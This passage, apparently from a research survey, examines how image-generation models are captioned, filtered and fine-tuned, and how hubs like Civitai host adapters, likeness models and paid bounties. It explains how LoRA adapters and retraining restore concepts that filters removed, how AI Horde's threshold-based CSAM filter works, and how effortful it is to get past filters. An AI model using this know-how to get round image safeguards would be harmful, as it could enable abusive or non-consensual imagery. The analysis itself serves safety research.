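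Wagner and Cetinic's argument does not depend on anyone's intent. They borrow from the sociology of technology the idea of inscription, in which people build their values into a tool and later users pass those values on without choosing them. Danbooru's community named what interested it, so its vocabulary has many sexual terms and few for nature or art history. A photographer might train an adapter on pictures of friends in a botanical garden and let a Danbooru tagger write the captions. The tagger may return a dozen labels for hair, clothing and posture and only one or two for the plants. People who use the adapter would then have fine control over the bodies and almost none over the garden, even though the photographer did not intend this.

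The argument is most persuasive when the tools are used outside their original setting. Danbooru's pictures are drawings, yet 991 adapters of real people had captions in its vocabulary. Wagner and Cetinic point out that the law may protect an objectionable drawing as artistic expression but forbid the same scene in a photorealistic style. Popular training programs offer Danbooru taggers alongside CLIP Interrogator, so a user can select this vocabulary from a menu.

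Its effect on what the models draw is harder to establish. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded checkpoints on Civitai the one-word prompts "woman" and "man", starting from the same random noise. The women were mostly nude, and the men often wore professional clothes. Some of these checkpoints specialised in sexual images, which makes the result less surprising. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the base models for most of them, showed a milder form of the same bias. Version 1.5 was trained on ordinary web captions, so at least part of the bias does not come from Danbooru.

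Images alone can carry a community's preferences into a model. Park and colleagues note that Danbooru has many more female characters than male ones, and they saw marked discrepancies in the first version of Illustrious. But they report solving the problem by removing unfocused annotations, which suggests that the labels had contributed.

Wagner and Cetinic studied finished adapters, so they could not separate the influence of the tags from that of the pictures. Their data support the claim that Danbooru's tag vocabulary is the usual one in captioned adapters and that it gives users precise names for sexual and sometimes abusive content. It is plausible but unproven that the vocabulary itself makes models more sexual or more misogynistic. To test this properly, researchers would train pairs of adapters on identical pictures, one with Danbooru's tags and one with neutral descriptions, and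 compare their responses to ordinary prompts.

The influence of the tags may also become harder to investigate. Oh and colleagues had a model write prose captions for Danbooru pictures, giving it each picture's tags and content rating and telling it to treat the tags as "grounding anchors". The captions read as ordinary English, so someone searching for lists of tags could easily miss where the wording came from.

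### Using the same labels to block images

Wagner and Cetinic also describe how Haidra, the group that develops AI Horde's software, uses a Danbooru tagger to help block abusive images. AI Horde had always banned sexual images of children, and at first it enforced the ban mainly by checking prompts for forbidden wording. dbzer0 spent weeks extending that filter as users found new phrasings, then decided to check the generated images as well.

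Each volunteer's computer now scores every picture it generates against two groups of terms, one for childhood and one for sexual content. Either kind of content is allowed without the other. In simplified form, the software blocks picture x when

s(x, a) ≥ τ_a  and  s(x, b) ≥ τ_b

where a and b are terms from the two groups, s is the CLIP score defined earlier, and τ_a and τ_b are thresholds. A swimming club could use the same rule on its website to allow pictures of dogs and pictures of its pool, but not of dogs in the pool. With both thresholds at 0.18, a picture that scored 0.21 for "dog" and 0.14 for "pool" would pass, and one that scored 0.21 and 0.20 would not. Such margins are realistic, since dbzer0 found that most terms score between 0.13 and 0.22. A small change in a threshold can therefore reverse many decisions.

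Danbooru plays a smaller part in this than Wagner and Cetinic's description implies. According to the documentation for AI Horde's *horde-safety*, the filter relies on CLIP Interrogator, and the Danbooru tagger is an optional addition that "significantly improves results for anime images". dbzer0 saw most of the false alarms on anime images, so the tagger helps where it is most needed. dbzer0 describes the filter as fairly accurate, without giving error rates, and never expected it to catch everything. Because the check runs on the volunteer's machine, the person requesting the picture cannot switch it off, as they could with a filter on their own computer.

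Danbooru's pictures have helped train other safety software. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper on the dataset that supplied Stable Diffusion's training images, describes a classifier built to flag sexual images. It was trained with harmless Danbooru pictures as examples of drawings and explicit ones as examples of sexual drawings. In the paper's test, the classifier caught 96.45% of the explicit pictures and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones.

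The flags later helped David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory find images of child abuse in LAION-5B, a use LAION had not planned. Thiel wrote the report *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, and Hendrix (2023) interviewed him in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. Thiel could not lawfully browse for such images, so he started with the entries that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be sexual and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches, and Thiel then searched the dataset for similar pictures. He found more than 1,000 verified abuse images, most of which LAION's classifier had rated over 90% likely to be sexual. Without those ratings, he would have had to search far more of the dataset's nearly six billion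 entries.

### What a curator should delete

If someone preparing a training set deletes the sexual tags but keeps the pictures, users can no longer use those tags to request the content. The model still learns from the pictures, though, and may produce similar ones unprompted, as Illustrious did. Deleting the tags also removes the easiest way to find the pictures again.

Deleting the pictures is more effective, but it also removes harmless ones. *MONET* accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer sexual pictures. In a collection of a million pictures of which 3% are sexual, LAION's classifier, at its reported error rates, would remove 28,935 of the 30,000 sexual pictures. It would also remove 77,212 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of the deleted pictures would have been acceptable. Harmless pictures of women would probably be deleted at a higher rate than those of men, because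 classifiers of this kind more often mistake them for explicit ones, as Wagner and Cetinic note.

Thiel told Hendrix that datasets like LAION-5B keep a log of changes, so removing a few thousand abuse images would publish a list of where to find them. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of another large web dataset, adds that people with an old copy could find the deleted images by comparing it with the new one. Cleaning a dataset also doesn't change models already trained on it. For these reasons, Thiel favours removing a whole category, such as all explicit material or all images of children, which would not single out the illegal pictures.

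The remaining option is to keep both the pictures and their labels. This worked for Park and colleagues, whose users could suppress sexual content by naming it. But users can also request the content with the same word, and once the weights are public the developer can't control which they do. Keeping labelled pictures therefore makes sense only for lawful content that the developer is willing to let the model produce. Images of child abuse and intimate images taken or shared without consent should not be in a training set under any label.

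For those images, the labels are useful before training rather than during it. A curator can use them to find suspect pictures, send possible abuse images to an organisation with the legal authority to check them, and train only on what is left. The curator can also use tags to count the pictures of children and the explicit pictures in a collection, and to remove one group entirely. Thiel attributes the early Stable Diffusion models' ability to produce AI CSAM partly to training on both kinds of picture.

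## How small adapters add what a base model left out

A curator decides which pictures a base model learns from, but anyone who downloads the model can train it further on other pictures. Users commonly alter open image models through full fine-tuning, textual inversion, LoRA and checkpoint merging. These methods differ in which numbers they change and in what the user can then share.

### Four ways to alter a model

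Full fine-tuning continues the original training on new pictures and lets every weight change. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of someone who trains a model further on images of cows to get better pictures of livestock. This produces a new checkpoint as large as the old one. For Stable Diffusion, that file can exceed 5 gigabytes, according to *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023).

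Textual inversion leaves the model's weights alone and adds a word to its vocabulary. A text encoder begins by replacing each word in a prompt, or part of a word, with a list of numbers called an embedding. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, searched for a new embedding v that would make a model reproduce a handful of pictures of one object:

v* = argmin over v of the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y_v))‖²

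Textual inversion learns an embedding v for a made-up word S. It minimises the same error that developers minimise when they train the denoiser ε_θ on noisy latents z_t, but it changes only v and leaves the denoiser's weights fixed. The caption y_v is a neutral phrase such as "a photo of S". For one object, a patterned teapot, the learned word captured details of colouring that written descriptions left out. A file with such a word takes up only about 30 kilobytes. However, the word can only call up what the unchanged denoiser can already draw.

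LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, also leaves the original weights unchanged, but it trains a small set of additional numbers that alter their effect. This changes how the denoiser behaves, so LoRA can teach it things that a new word could not.

Checkpoint merging requires no training. The user takes two existing checkpoints and averages them weight by weight, as *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) describes:

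θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the complete lists of weights in the two models, and λ is the share that comes from the first. If a weight is 0.30 in a model for landscapes and 0.50 in a model for ink drawings, an equal merge sets it to 0.40. The two lists have to match position by position, so users normally merge models derived from the same base model.

| Method | What changes | What the user can share |
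|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight in the model | A complete checkpoint |
| Textual inversion | One or a few new embeddings; no weights in the denoiser | A tiny file that needs a checkpoint |
| LoRA | A compact update added to chosen weight matrices | A small adapter that needs a checkpoint |
| Checkpoint merging | Every weight, by averaging existing models | A complete checkpoint |

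Of 232,164 items on Civitai in January 2025, 94% were adapters and 4% were complete checkpoints, according to Wagner and Cetinic. Adapters are probably so common in large part because they are small.

### The arithmetic of LoRA

Hu, Shen and colleagues developed the method at Microsoft for language models and described it in *LoRA* (2021). Each fully fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, took up 350 gigabytes. With LoRA, they could store the changes for one task in about 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions needed about 354 gigabytes in total, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

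Much of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of weights. Full fine-tuning replaces a matrix W with W + ΔW, where the change ΔW has as many entries as W itself. Hu and colleagues suspected that useful changes have a simple structure, which two much thinner matrices could represent:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

- W is the original weight matrix, with d rows and k columns. It stays fixed during training.
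- B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W.
- r is the rank, which limits how many independent patterns the change can contain. It is much smaller than d or k.
- α is a constant that sets the strength of the update. Dividing it by r reduces the need to adjust other settings when the rank changes.
- W′ is the matrix that the altered model uses.

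The matrix A reduces the k numbers entering a layer to r numbers, and B expands those into d numbers, one for each of the layer's outputs. B is all zeros when training starts, so the adapter has no effect at first. Training changes only A and B.

If W has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, it has 1,638,400 entries. At rank 16, B has 1,280 × 16 = 20,480 entries and A has another 20,480. The adapter stores 40,960 numbers for this matrix, 2.5% of the original count.

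An update of rank 16 cannot make every change that full fine-tuning could, but in practice this often matters little. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough for GPT-3, even though its matrices allowed a rank of up to 12,288. Image adapters also seem to contain much redundancy. In *ZipLoRA*, Shah, Ruiz and colleagues (2023) set the smallest 90% of the values in an adapter's update to zero, and the pictures were just as good.

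A user can keep an adapter as a separate file or calculate W′ once and save it in a new checkpoint. Subtracting the same update later restores W. Someone who receives only the combined checkpoint can't recover W this way or tell from the weights alone which part came from an adapter.

### A teapot in watercolour

Since an adapter works by addition, a user can add several to the same checkpoint. Suppose one adapter reproduces a particular teapot, another reproduces a watercolour style, and their makers trained both on the same base model. The combined matrix is:

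W′ = W + w_pot · ΔW_pot + w_style · ΔW_style

Each ΔW is one adapter's (α/r)BA, and the user picks the strengths w_pot and w_style. Nobody has to find or paint a watercolour of that teapot, and the makers of the two adapters need not know about each other.

Merging two full checkpoints amounts to the same thing if each is the same base model plus an adapter, as *ScoreFusion* (2024) points out:

λ(W + ΔW₁) + (1 − λ)(W + ΔW₂) = W + λΔW₁ + (1 − λ)ΔW₂

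Because the two updates are trained separately, they can overlap. Shah and colleagues measured the overlap by comparing the updates' matching columns. Adding two matching columns preserves both if they point in unrelated directions, but if they point in similar directions, the sum mixes them and the model becomes worse at both the subject and the style.

A column with two entries shows why. Suppose the teapot adapter changes it by (3, 0) and the watercolour adapter by (0, 2). The sum is (3, 2), which contains each change in full. If the watercolour adapter's change is (2, 0) instead, the sum is (5, 0), a larger change in that direction than either adapter learned. If it is (−2, 0), the sum is (1, 0), and most of the teapot adapter's change is lost. The user might then get a watercolour of a different teapot, or the right teapot in a style closer to a photograph.

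Users try to correct this by adjusting the adapters' strengths. Shah and colleagues found that trial and error sometimes works but is slow, and that settings for one pair of adapters don't reliably suit another. Their method learns a separate strength for every column, so overlapping columns interfere less. *NP-LoRA* (2025) removes the part of the subject's update that overlaps with the style's most important directions.

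Two objects are harder to combine than an object and a style. A watercolour style can apply to the whole picture, but a teapot and a vase each need their own place, and an ordinary adapter acts everywhere. In *MORE*, Xia (2026) trained separate adapters for 20 subjects, including a teapot, a vase and several toys, and prompted a FLUX model to draw them in pairs. In the main test, adding the two adapters kept both subjects in 1.7% of the pictures. The base model without adapters reached 26.7%, because it could at least draw an ordinary teapot beside an ordinary vase. With the adapters, one object typically vanished. In other pictures, the two fused or appeared in a split-screen collage.

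All of Xia's adapters used the same trigger word, the made-up word that calls up an adapter's subject. This probably made confusion more likely, but Xia considers such overlap typical of adapters that people share. Xia's method merges the adapters in a way that preserves each one's response to its own subject, then confines each subject's part to its own region while the layout is forming. It raised the share of pictures with both subjects to 94.2% when the user specified where each should go, and to 70.0% when software chose the positions. Researchers are making progress on reducing interference between adapters, so developers shouldn't rely on it as a safeguard.

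### Putting back what a filter removed

A developer can filter a concept out of the pictures used to train W, but the adapter's maker chooses the pictures used to train A and B. For this reason, Wagner and Cetinic expect improving base datasets to have only a limited effect on the harms of personalised models. The collections that users train on are small and mostly undisclosed, so the developer cannot filter them.

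*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* tested whether this holds even when a filter misses nothing. The researchers needed a harmless concept that the model had certainly never seen, so they chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was finished. They tried the character's name and 20 written descriptions, five times each, and never got a picture of it. After further training on pictures of Sprigatito, the model drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts, by one researcher's count. "Gatito" is Spanish for "kitten", which might have given the model a hint, so the team repeated the test with the name's letters scrambled and got 85 out of 100.

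Sprigatito is a fairly easy case, though. Stable Diffusion had been trained on plenty of images of cats and cartoon characters, so it had much less to learn than a model trained without any images of animals. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) makes the similar point that large models' training may cover so many basic elements that much of what seems new to them is a new combination of those elements.

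Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) got a different result with much smaller models. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, they found that fine-tuning was generally not enough to give new abilities to models trained only on simple coloured shapes. They caution against applying their findings directly to large models, but the two experiments together suggest that an adapter's success depends partly on how much related material the base model learned. A filter that removes a whole category should then be harder to undo than one that removes a few specific things, which further supports David Thiel's preference for the broader filter.

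Removing a category from the training data can also make a model worse at drawing other things. In the Sprigatito study, a model trained on face photographs with the children filtered out became worse at drawing playgrounds. The researchers think the filter had also removed most of the pictures of playgrounds.

Civitai lets users offer payment for content they want someone else to make. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that tools that steer models toward content they weren't trained to generate dominate these requests. The requests include fictional characters, artistic styles and clothing as well as sexual material.

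### Combining things learned separately

A model can also draw a concept that was in none of its training pictures, because it learned the concept's parts from different pictures. Okawa and colleagues studied this with circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. A model needs only four of the eight combinations to learn how each property varies: large red circles, and the three combinations that differ from them in only shape, colour or size. It can then learn to draw small blue triangles without any in its training pictures.

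The researchers scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were correct:

P(all correct) = P(shape) × P(colour) × P(size)

If a model has a 60% chance of getting each of three parts right, and those chances are independent, it gets all three right about 22% of the time. If each chance rises to 90%, it gets all three right about 73% of the time. Modest progress on each part can therefore make the ability to combine them seem to appear suddenly. If a developer tests a model for an unwanted combination and doesn't find it, a slightly better version may still produce it.

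Larger models combine concepts less predictably. Okawa and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in novel colours, but when they asked for a panda in an unusual colour, it tended to change the background or the lighting instead. They suspect its training data contained no pandas in different colours.

Thorn, a child-safety organisation, warns in *Safety by Design One Year of Progress* that removing abuse images from training data is not enough, since a model may still produce such images by combining what it learned from other pictures. Stability AI acknowledges in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* that some models carry the same risk.

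### Tricking a model and retraining it

Adding a trained adapter to an image model changes what the model draws in response to ordinary words. Using an odd wording to slip past a filter leaves the model unchanged, so the trick works only if the model can already draw the thing in question.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* puts both approaches into one measure of effort:

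T = t₁ + t₂ · Q

T is the total time, t₁ is the time to alter the model, and t₂ is the time to make and check one picture. Q is the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen probability of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a model draws a clock showing the requested time in one picture out of five. A user who relies on prompts spends no time altering the model, so t₁ is zero, but needs 14 attempts for a 95% chance of a correct clock. If an adapter raises p to 0.87, the rate in the Sprigatito test, two attempts are enough. Only the adapter's maker has to spend time training it, and everyone who downloads the finished file gets the higher success rate almost immediately.

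The two kinds of model therefore need different defences. The paper recommends that developers of closed models try to make Q very large. For open models, it suggests raising t₁ towards the effort of training a model from scratch, which is the aim of research on weights that resist fine-tuning. Some companies do let customers fine-tune closed models, but the training runs on the company's machines, so the company can inspect the data and refuse the job.

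### What image editors change

Newer models can follow an instruction about a picture that the user supplies, such as "put this bird in a cinema". Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, describe how Black Forest Labs built an editor of this kind. They trained it to sample from

p(x | y, c)

where x is the new picture, y is the reference picture and c is the written instruction. If y is empty, the task is ordinary text-to-image generation.

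An encoder converts the reference picture into small pieces, and the software places these alongside the pieces of the new picture. Each piece has a label that records its position and which of the two pictures it comes from. The denoiser can then compare any part of the new picture with any part of the reference, much as it compares the picture with the words of a prompt. The model learned which features to carry over and which to change by training on millions of related pictures. The team demonstrated this with a cartoon-like bird, which the editor placed in a bar, a cinema and a grocery shop without any change to the model's weights or an adapter trained for the bird.

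An editor can also take a person's face from one uploaded photograph, so the user no longer needs a likeness model (a checkpoint or adapter trained to depict that person). This weakens the adapter argument as it applies to likeness. If a hub removes every likeness model, people can still use an editor to depict the same individuals. Leaving someone's photographs out of the training data also offers little protection, because the user supplies the face. Protection now depends largely on which requests the editors refuse, and researchers have begun to audit this.

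Likeness models are still useful, however. In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) compared editors with LoRA adapters for individual people, using about 300 profiles. The editors usually made good pictures, but the face often drifted from the original. For GPT-Image-2, a closed model from OpenAI, average similarity to the real face fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 over four successive edits, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Adapters generally produced a closer resemblance, though results varied from person to person and the pictures were often worse. Combining adapters for several people sharply reduced the resemblance.

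These comparisons need some caution because Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, which sells a competing product that came out ahead of both approaches. When they asked for entirely new pictures, they also gave the editors one reference photograph, whereas the adapters had learned from a larger set. That difference partly reflects how people use the tools, but an editor that accepts many references might do better than this test suggests.

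Reference photographs can replace some adapters for styles and unusual objects, but a single picture carries less information than a varied training set. An image-editing model can take the appearance of one person or object from a reference photograph, but the rest of the picture still has to come from the model's weights. If a developer has filtered out or suppressed a whole category of images, an ordinary photograph of someone will not restore it, though further training might.

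Open-weight image editors can also serve as the base for an adapter. *KINESYS* (2026) fine-tunes an editor with LoRA to reproduce a visual effect from an example while keeping the rest of the picture intact, and it outperformed the other open-weight editors in its tests. Han's AnimeAdapter needs no further training for each new character and also works with LoRA adapters.

Black Forest Labs filtered Kontext's training data to prevent non-consensual intimate imagery and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. For the same purpose, it used adversarial training, which exposes a model to attempts at misuse so that it learns to resist them. Users can still retrain the downloadable version.

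## What a fine-tuning hub adds to the files it hosts

To use an adapter someone else trained, a person has to find out that it exists, download it, pair it with the right checkpoint and learn which words call up its subject. A fine-tuning hub takes care of most of this. Some hubs also run the model on their own computers, so people can use it without a powerful graphics card.

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) places these hubs in a larger family of sites that also share models for text, speech and other tasks. The key feature of these sites is that outsiders can upload models. Midjourney, a popular image service, doesn't qualify because its users can generate pictures but can't easily upload or download altered models. Hugging Face, Civitai and GitHub, a site for sharing software, all qualify. Civitai started in 2022 as its founder's "personal passion project", according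 to the company. Ghosh and colleagues report that by November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month.

### From a file to a service

If someone uploads an adapter that draws origami dragons to a plain file host, only people who already have the link will find it. On Civitai, the creator can tag it "origami" and "dragon", and anyone who searches for those words may find it. Hawkins and colleagues chose Civitai for their survey of likeness models partly because its searchable tags are much more detailed than Hugging Face's.

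The adapter's page also has instructions for using it. In *Monet* (unrelated to the training dataset of the same name), Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) examined 23,947 model listings on eight hubs, each advertising something that at least one hub prohibits or restricts, such as sexual content or copyrighted characters. Of these listings, 92% named the base model and 77% gave trigger words. The most common triggers were plain labels for the number of figures and the length of their hair, much like Danbooru's tags. In a test of 170 of the models, adding the creator's triggers raised average picture quality from 3.83 to 4.00 on a five-point scale, but the pictures followed the rest of the prompt less closely.

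Example images help too, because many come with the prompt that produced them, and a beginner can copy that prompt and change a few words. In *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected data on 2.7 million images posted by December 2023, of which 1.5 million had a prompt attached.

The table compares three hubs with a plain file host and a typical social network. The entries on running models and paying creators follow Gorwa and Veale's survey of November 2023.

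| Function | Plain file host | Hugging Face | Civitai | Tensor.Art | Social network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores models that users upload | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Helps strangers find them | No | Search | Search, detailed tags, rankings | Search | Helps them find posts |
| Names the base model and triggers | No | Sometimes | Usually | Usually | No |
| Shows example images and reactions | No | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without the model |
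| Runs uploaded models | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pays creators | No | No | Yes | No | Sometimes |

Hugging Face resembles a software library where research institutes and companies publish their work. Gorwa and Veale describe a Hugging Face service that let customers train a model by uploading a dataset, without writing code. Civitai and Tensor.Art concentrate on images and borrow more from social networks. On Civitai, users follow one another, comment on models and post the pictures they make with them. A popular picture can lead other users directly to the model that made it.

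Wang and colleagues found that the listings in their sample averaged 1,549 downloads and 202 likes on Civitai, 699 downloads and 15 likes on Hugging Face, and only 3 downloads but 30 likes on Tensor.Art. Tensor.Art users probably run the models on the site instead of downloading them, in which case download counts greatly understate use there.

### When a host stops being neutral

Civitai told Thorn that it does not develop its own generative models, according to Thorn's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*. That fairly describes where the files come from, but not what the company does with them. A company that only stores files and returns them to anyone with the link can reasonably claim to be neutral. Offering basic search weakens that claim slightly. Ranking and featuring models weaken it more, because the company decides what counts as success and which models newcomers see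 first.

A hub differs most from a plain file host when it runs models. The company or a contractor then produces the picture and can inspect both the request and the result, which a file host cannot do. Civitai's generator once relied on a contractor, OctoML, which began blocking images with its own filter, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*.

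A hub can withdraw some of these functions while keeping others. In 2022 a researcher uploaded to Hugging Face a text model trained on posts from an extremist forum. Gorwa and Veale recount that the company's chief executive first offered to leave the model online if the researcher added warnings and switched off the demonstration and one-click deployment. The company later blocked it completely. In April 2025 Civitai stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find, but continued to host it, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

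One company can also store the files while another makes them easy to find. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, a reporter found thousands of likeness models on Hugging Face by searching another site's index with data from Wagner and Cetinic.

### What people publish on Civitai

Civitai had 87,042 models in December 2023, when Wei and colleagues collected their data. Thirteen months later, Wagner and Cetinic counted 232,164 items, about 2.7 times as many, most of them adapters.

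Most of these models have ordinary creative purposes. Wei and colleagues sorted the 500 most common model tags into themes and found that 65% of models had a tag for fictional characters or entertainment and 35% had one for an artistic style or culture. About 17% had a sexual tag. These figures overlap because a model could belong to several themes. Among creators with at least three models, more than 58% had published nothing with a sexual tag or a tag suggesting a real person.

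Of the 30 most downloaded adapters in Wagner and Cetinic's data, 14 were general tools for tasks such as correcting badly drawn hands, adding detail or deepening shadows. Others imitated Chinese ink painting and comic-book line art, and at least six were plainly sexual. Someone illustrating a children's book and someone making pornography may well use the same tool for correcting hands.

The images people post are more sexual than the models they publish. Among more than 40 million images, Wagner and Cetinic found that the share rated not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. In a sample of about 40,000 images, software identified just over six female figures for every male one.

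Civitai rates images PG, PG-13, R, X or XXX, and Wagner and Cetinic count everything above PG as not safe for work when they break down the ratings by gender. PG-13 includes revealing clothing and light gore, so the 80% figure probably includes many pictures that could appear in a film for teenagers. The ratings also come partly from automatic classifiers, whose bias against pictures of women could raise the figure every month. But that bias would explain an increase only if the classifiers or the mix of pictures had changed. An increase this large very likely reflects a real change in what people posted.

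Wei and colleagues found that 88% of images labelled not safe for work came from models without that label. In about two-fifths of those cases, the prompt itself was explicit. A hub that removed every model advertised as sexual would therefore still host the models used to make most of its sexual images.

### Which models attract attention

Wei and colleagues also compared how users responded to different kinds of model. Civitai labels some models as adult and some as depicting real people, and the researchers compared each group with all the models that lacked the label:

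| Average per model | Adult models | All others | Likeness models | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 3,843 | 1,156 | 582 | 1,539 |
| Favourites | 569 | 177 | 67 | 238 |
| Comments | 4.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Tips, in Buzz | 70 | 37 | 7 | 45 |
| Images posted on Civitai | 36 | 24 | 11 | 28 |

Adult models did better than other models on every measure, and likeness models did worse. A likeness model interests only people who want pictures of that one person, whereas an adapter for a pose or a style works with any subject. Likeness models may still do substantial harm despite their low figures, which leave out images kept off the site. Civitai did not allow users to post explicit images of real people, so anyone who made them had reason not to post them there.

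The researchers then mapped who followed whom among 214,218 users. They measured how many followers each creator had, how influential those followers were, and how often the creator linked groups of users who otherwise had little connection. The median creator who had shared at least three adult or likeness models had 1.5 times as many followers as the median among other active model creators. These creators were also much more likely to link separate groups, though their followers were almost equally influential. Among people who posted images, the median creator of adult content had several times as many followers as the others.

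Wei and colleagues suggest that these positions give abusive content more exposure. That may be true, but the comparison does not adjust for how much each creator had posted. A creator with 200 models is more likely than one with three models to have shared three adult ones, and is also likely to have more followers. The study shows that creators of adult content were prominent on Civitai, but it does not establish that the content caused their prominence.

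### How Civitai rewards creators

Buzz is Civitai's own currency, and users buy it at 1,000 to the dollar. At first, creators earned it mainly through tips. In Wei and colleagues' data, the average adult model had earned Buzz worth about seven cents and the average likeness model less than one cent, so few people can have made models for the money.

Later arrangements tied earnings more closely to use. Civitai's *Creator Compensation* announced that 25% of the Buzz spent on the site's image generator would go to the creators of the models and adapters used. If users spent 100,000 Buzz, worth $100, on pictures made with a dragon adapter and a landscape checkpoint, the two creators would share 25,000 Buzz. Civitai's first cash-out programme paid a dollar per 1,000 Buzz, less a 30% fee, so their combined share would have been worth $17.50.

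Creators can also charge for early access to a model for a limited time before it becomes free, and Civitai says they keep all the Buzz from those sales. Civitai's *Creator Program v2 ToS* limits a later version of the cash-out programme to paying members with a high enough "Creator Score", which depends on engagement and activity. Users also vote on which models to feature in the generator. Wagner and Cetinic report that the site once had a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models.

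None of these rules mentions sexual content, but they pay for popularity, and adult models are more popular. Civitai has since partly separated adult content from the rest. It says it opened a safe-for-work site with its own creator programme and its own currency, which users can buy with a credit card. Sogni's *Civitai alternative* (2026), a competitor's sales page, adds that the full catalogue has been on another site since April 2026 and that users there can pay only in cryptocurrency.

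Customers also pay for commissions outside the hubs. Wang and colleagues traced 668 listings on three hubs to one commissioning business, which listed prices for 649 characters and art styles and displayed 914 completed orders. Free models on a hub serve as advertising for a business like this.

### What people pay others to make

In October 2023, Civitai introduced bounties, which are paid requests funded in Buzz. The requester writes a description, adds example pictures and sets a deadline. Other users submit entries, and the requester rewards one or more of them. Soon after the launch, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one bounty for a model of a private person with no significant presence online.

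Ghosh and colleagues collected the 4,847 bounties publicly listed from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025. Of these, 2,984 were for LoRA adapters and 1,475 for images. Requesters had awarded a prize in 84% of cases. The researchers first counted a bounty as adult if Civitai rated any of its example pictures R or above. They then used a language model, GPT-4.1, to check the text of the remaining requests, since some requesters specified adult content only there.

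By this method, 48% of the bounties sought adult content and 30%, the next largest group, sought fictional characters. Adult content made up 69% of video bounties and 47% of LoRA bounties. Its share grew over the period and passed half of each week's bounties by September 2024. "Adult" covers more than sex here, because an R rating can also mean graphic violence. Only 17% of bounties had an example picture in the most explicit category.

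About 7% of the requests, 323 in all, were for real people. Of these, 289 were for women, 31 for men and one for a non-binary person, while the other two were for several people or did not specify. Actors were by far the largest group. Only 24 requests were openly for adult content, though people could later use adapters made for the other 299 in sexual pictures. In four cases, the requester claimed to be the person shown or that person's spouse, which other users had no way to check.

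The payments were small. Adult bounties paid an average of $6.00 and the others $5.30, for a total of about $27,000. Amounts varied widely, with a standard deviation of over $10 in both groups. Some requesters also discussed paying several entrants privately, so the true total was higher. Still, a premium of 70 cents seems unlikely to have drawn many creators into adult work.

To measure how far a few people dominated the requests, the researchers used the Gini coefficient:

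G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the number of bounties that requester i posted, and n is the number of requesters. G is 0 if everyone posted the same number and approaches 1 if one person posted nearly all of them. Suppose four members of a railway club each post one bounty for pictures of trains, and a fifth member posts six. The differences add up to 40 and the denominator is 2 × 5 × 10 = 100, so G is 0.40.

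Bounties for real people were somewhat more concentrated among the most active requesters than bounties for safe-for-work or adult content, but the differences were modest. G was 0.45 for real people, 0.41 for safe-for-work requests and 0.37 for adult content. The most active fifth of requesters posted 56%, 53% and 49% of the bounties in these groups, respectively. A hub that acted only against that fifth would miss 44% of the bounties for real people.

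Another weakness of the study is that only one person checked the classifications, to limit exposure to disturbing images. The figure of 323 is also probably too low. GPT-4.1 refused to process the most explicit pictures, so the researchers used only titles and descriptions to look for real people in bounties already rated adult, and they may have missed requests that identified someone only in a photograph. Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, and any that it deleted before the researchers collected their data would also be missing.

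The bounties also give some idea of the demand for lawful adult work. Only about 1% of the adult requests openly asked for a real person's likeness. Many of the others may have been lawful requests for drawings or invented adults, though the researchers did not check this.

### Whether hubs create the demand

Wagner and Cetinic argue that Civitai's rewards encourage sensational content, which then becomes normal and attracts more of the same. On this view, the hub creates part of the demand it serves. Alternatively, people may have wanted this content anyway, and the hub's public counts merely make that demand visible.

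There is good evidence that some demand does not depend on a hub's rewards. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) analysed 24,105 items of AI-made sexual imagery posted on one anonymous forum over 41 days, where users asked for images and a small group of regulars supplied many of them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that after Civitai removed likeness models in May 2025, forum posts sharing tools for making such images rose briefly in July and August. People also made thousands of likeness models on Civitai while earning almost nothing in tips.

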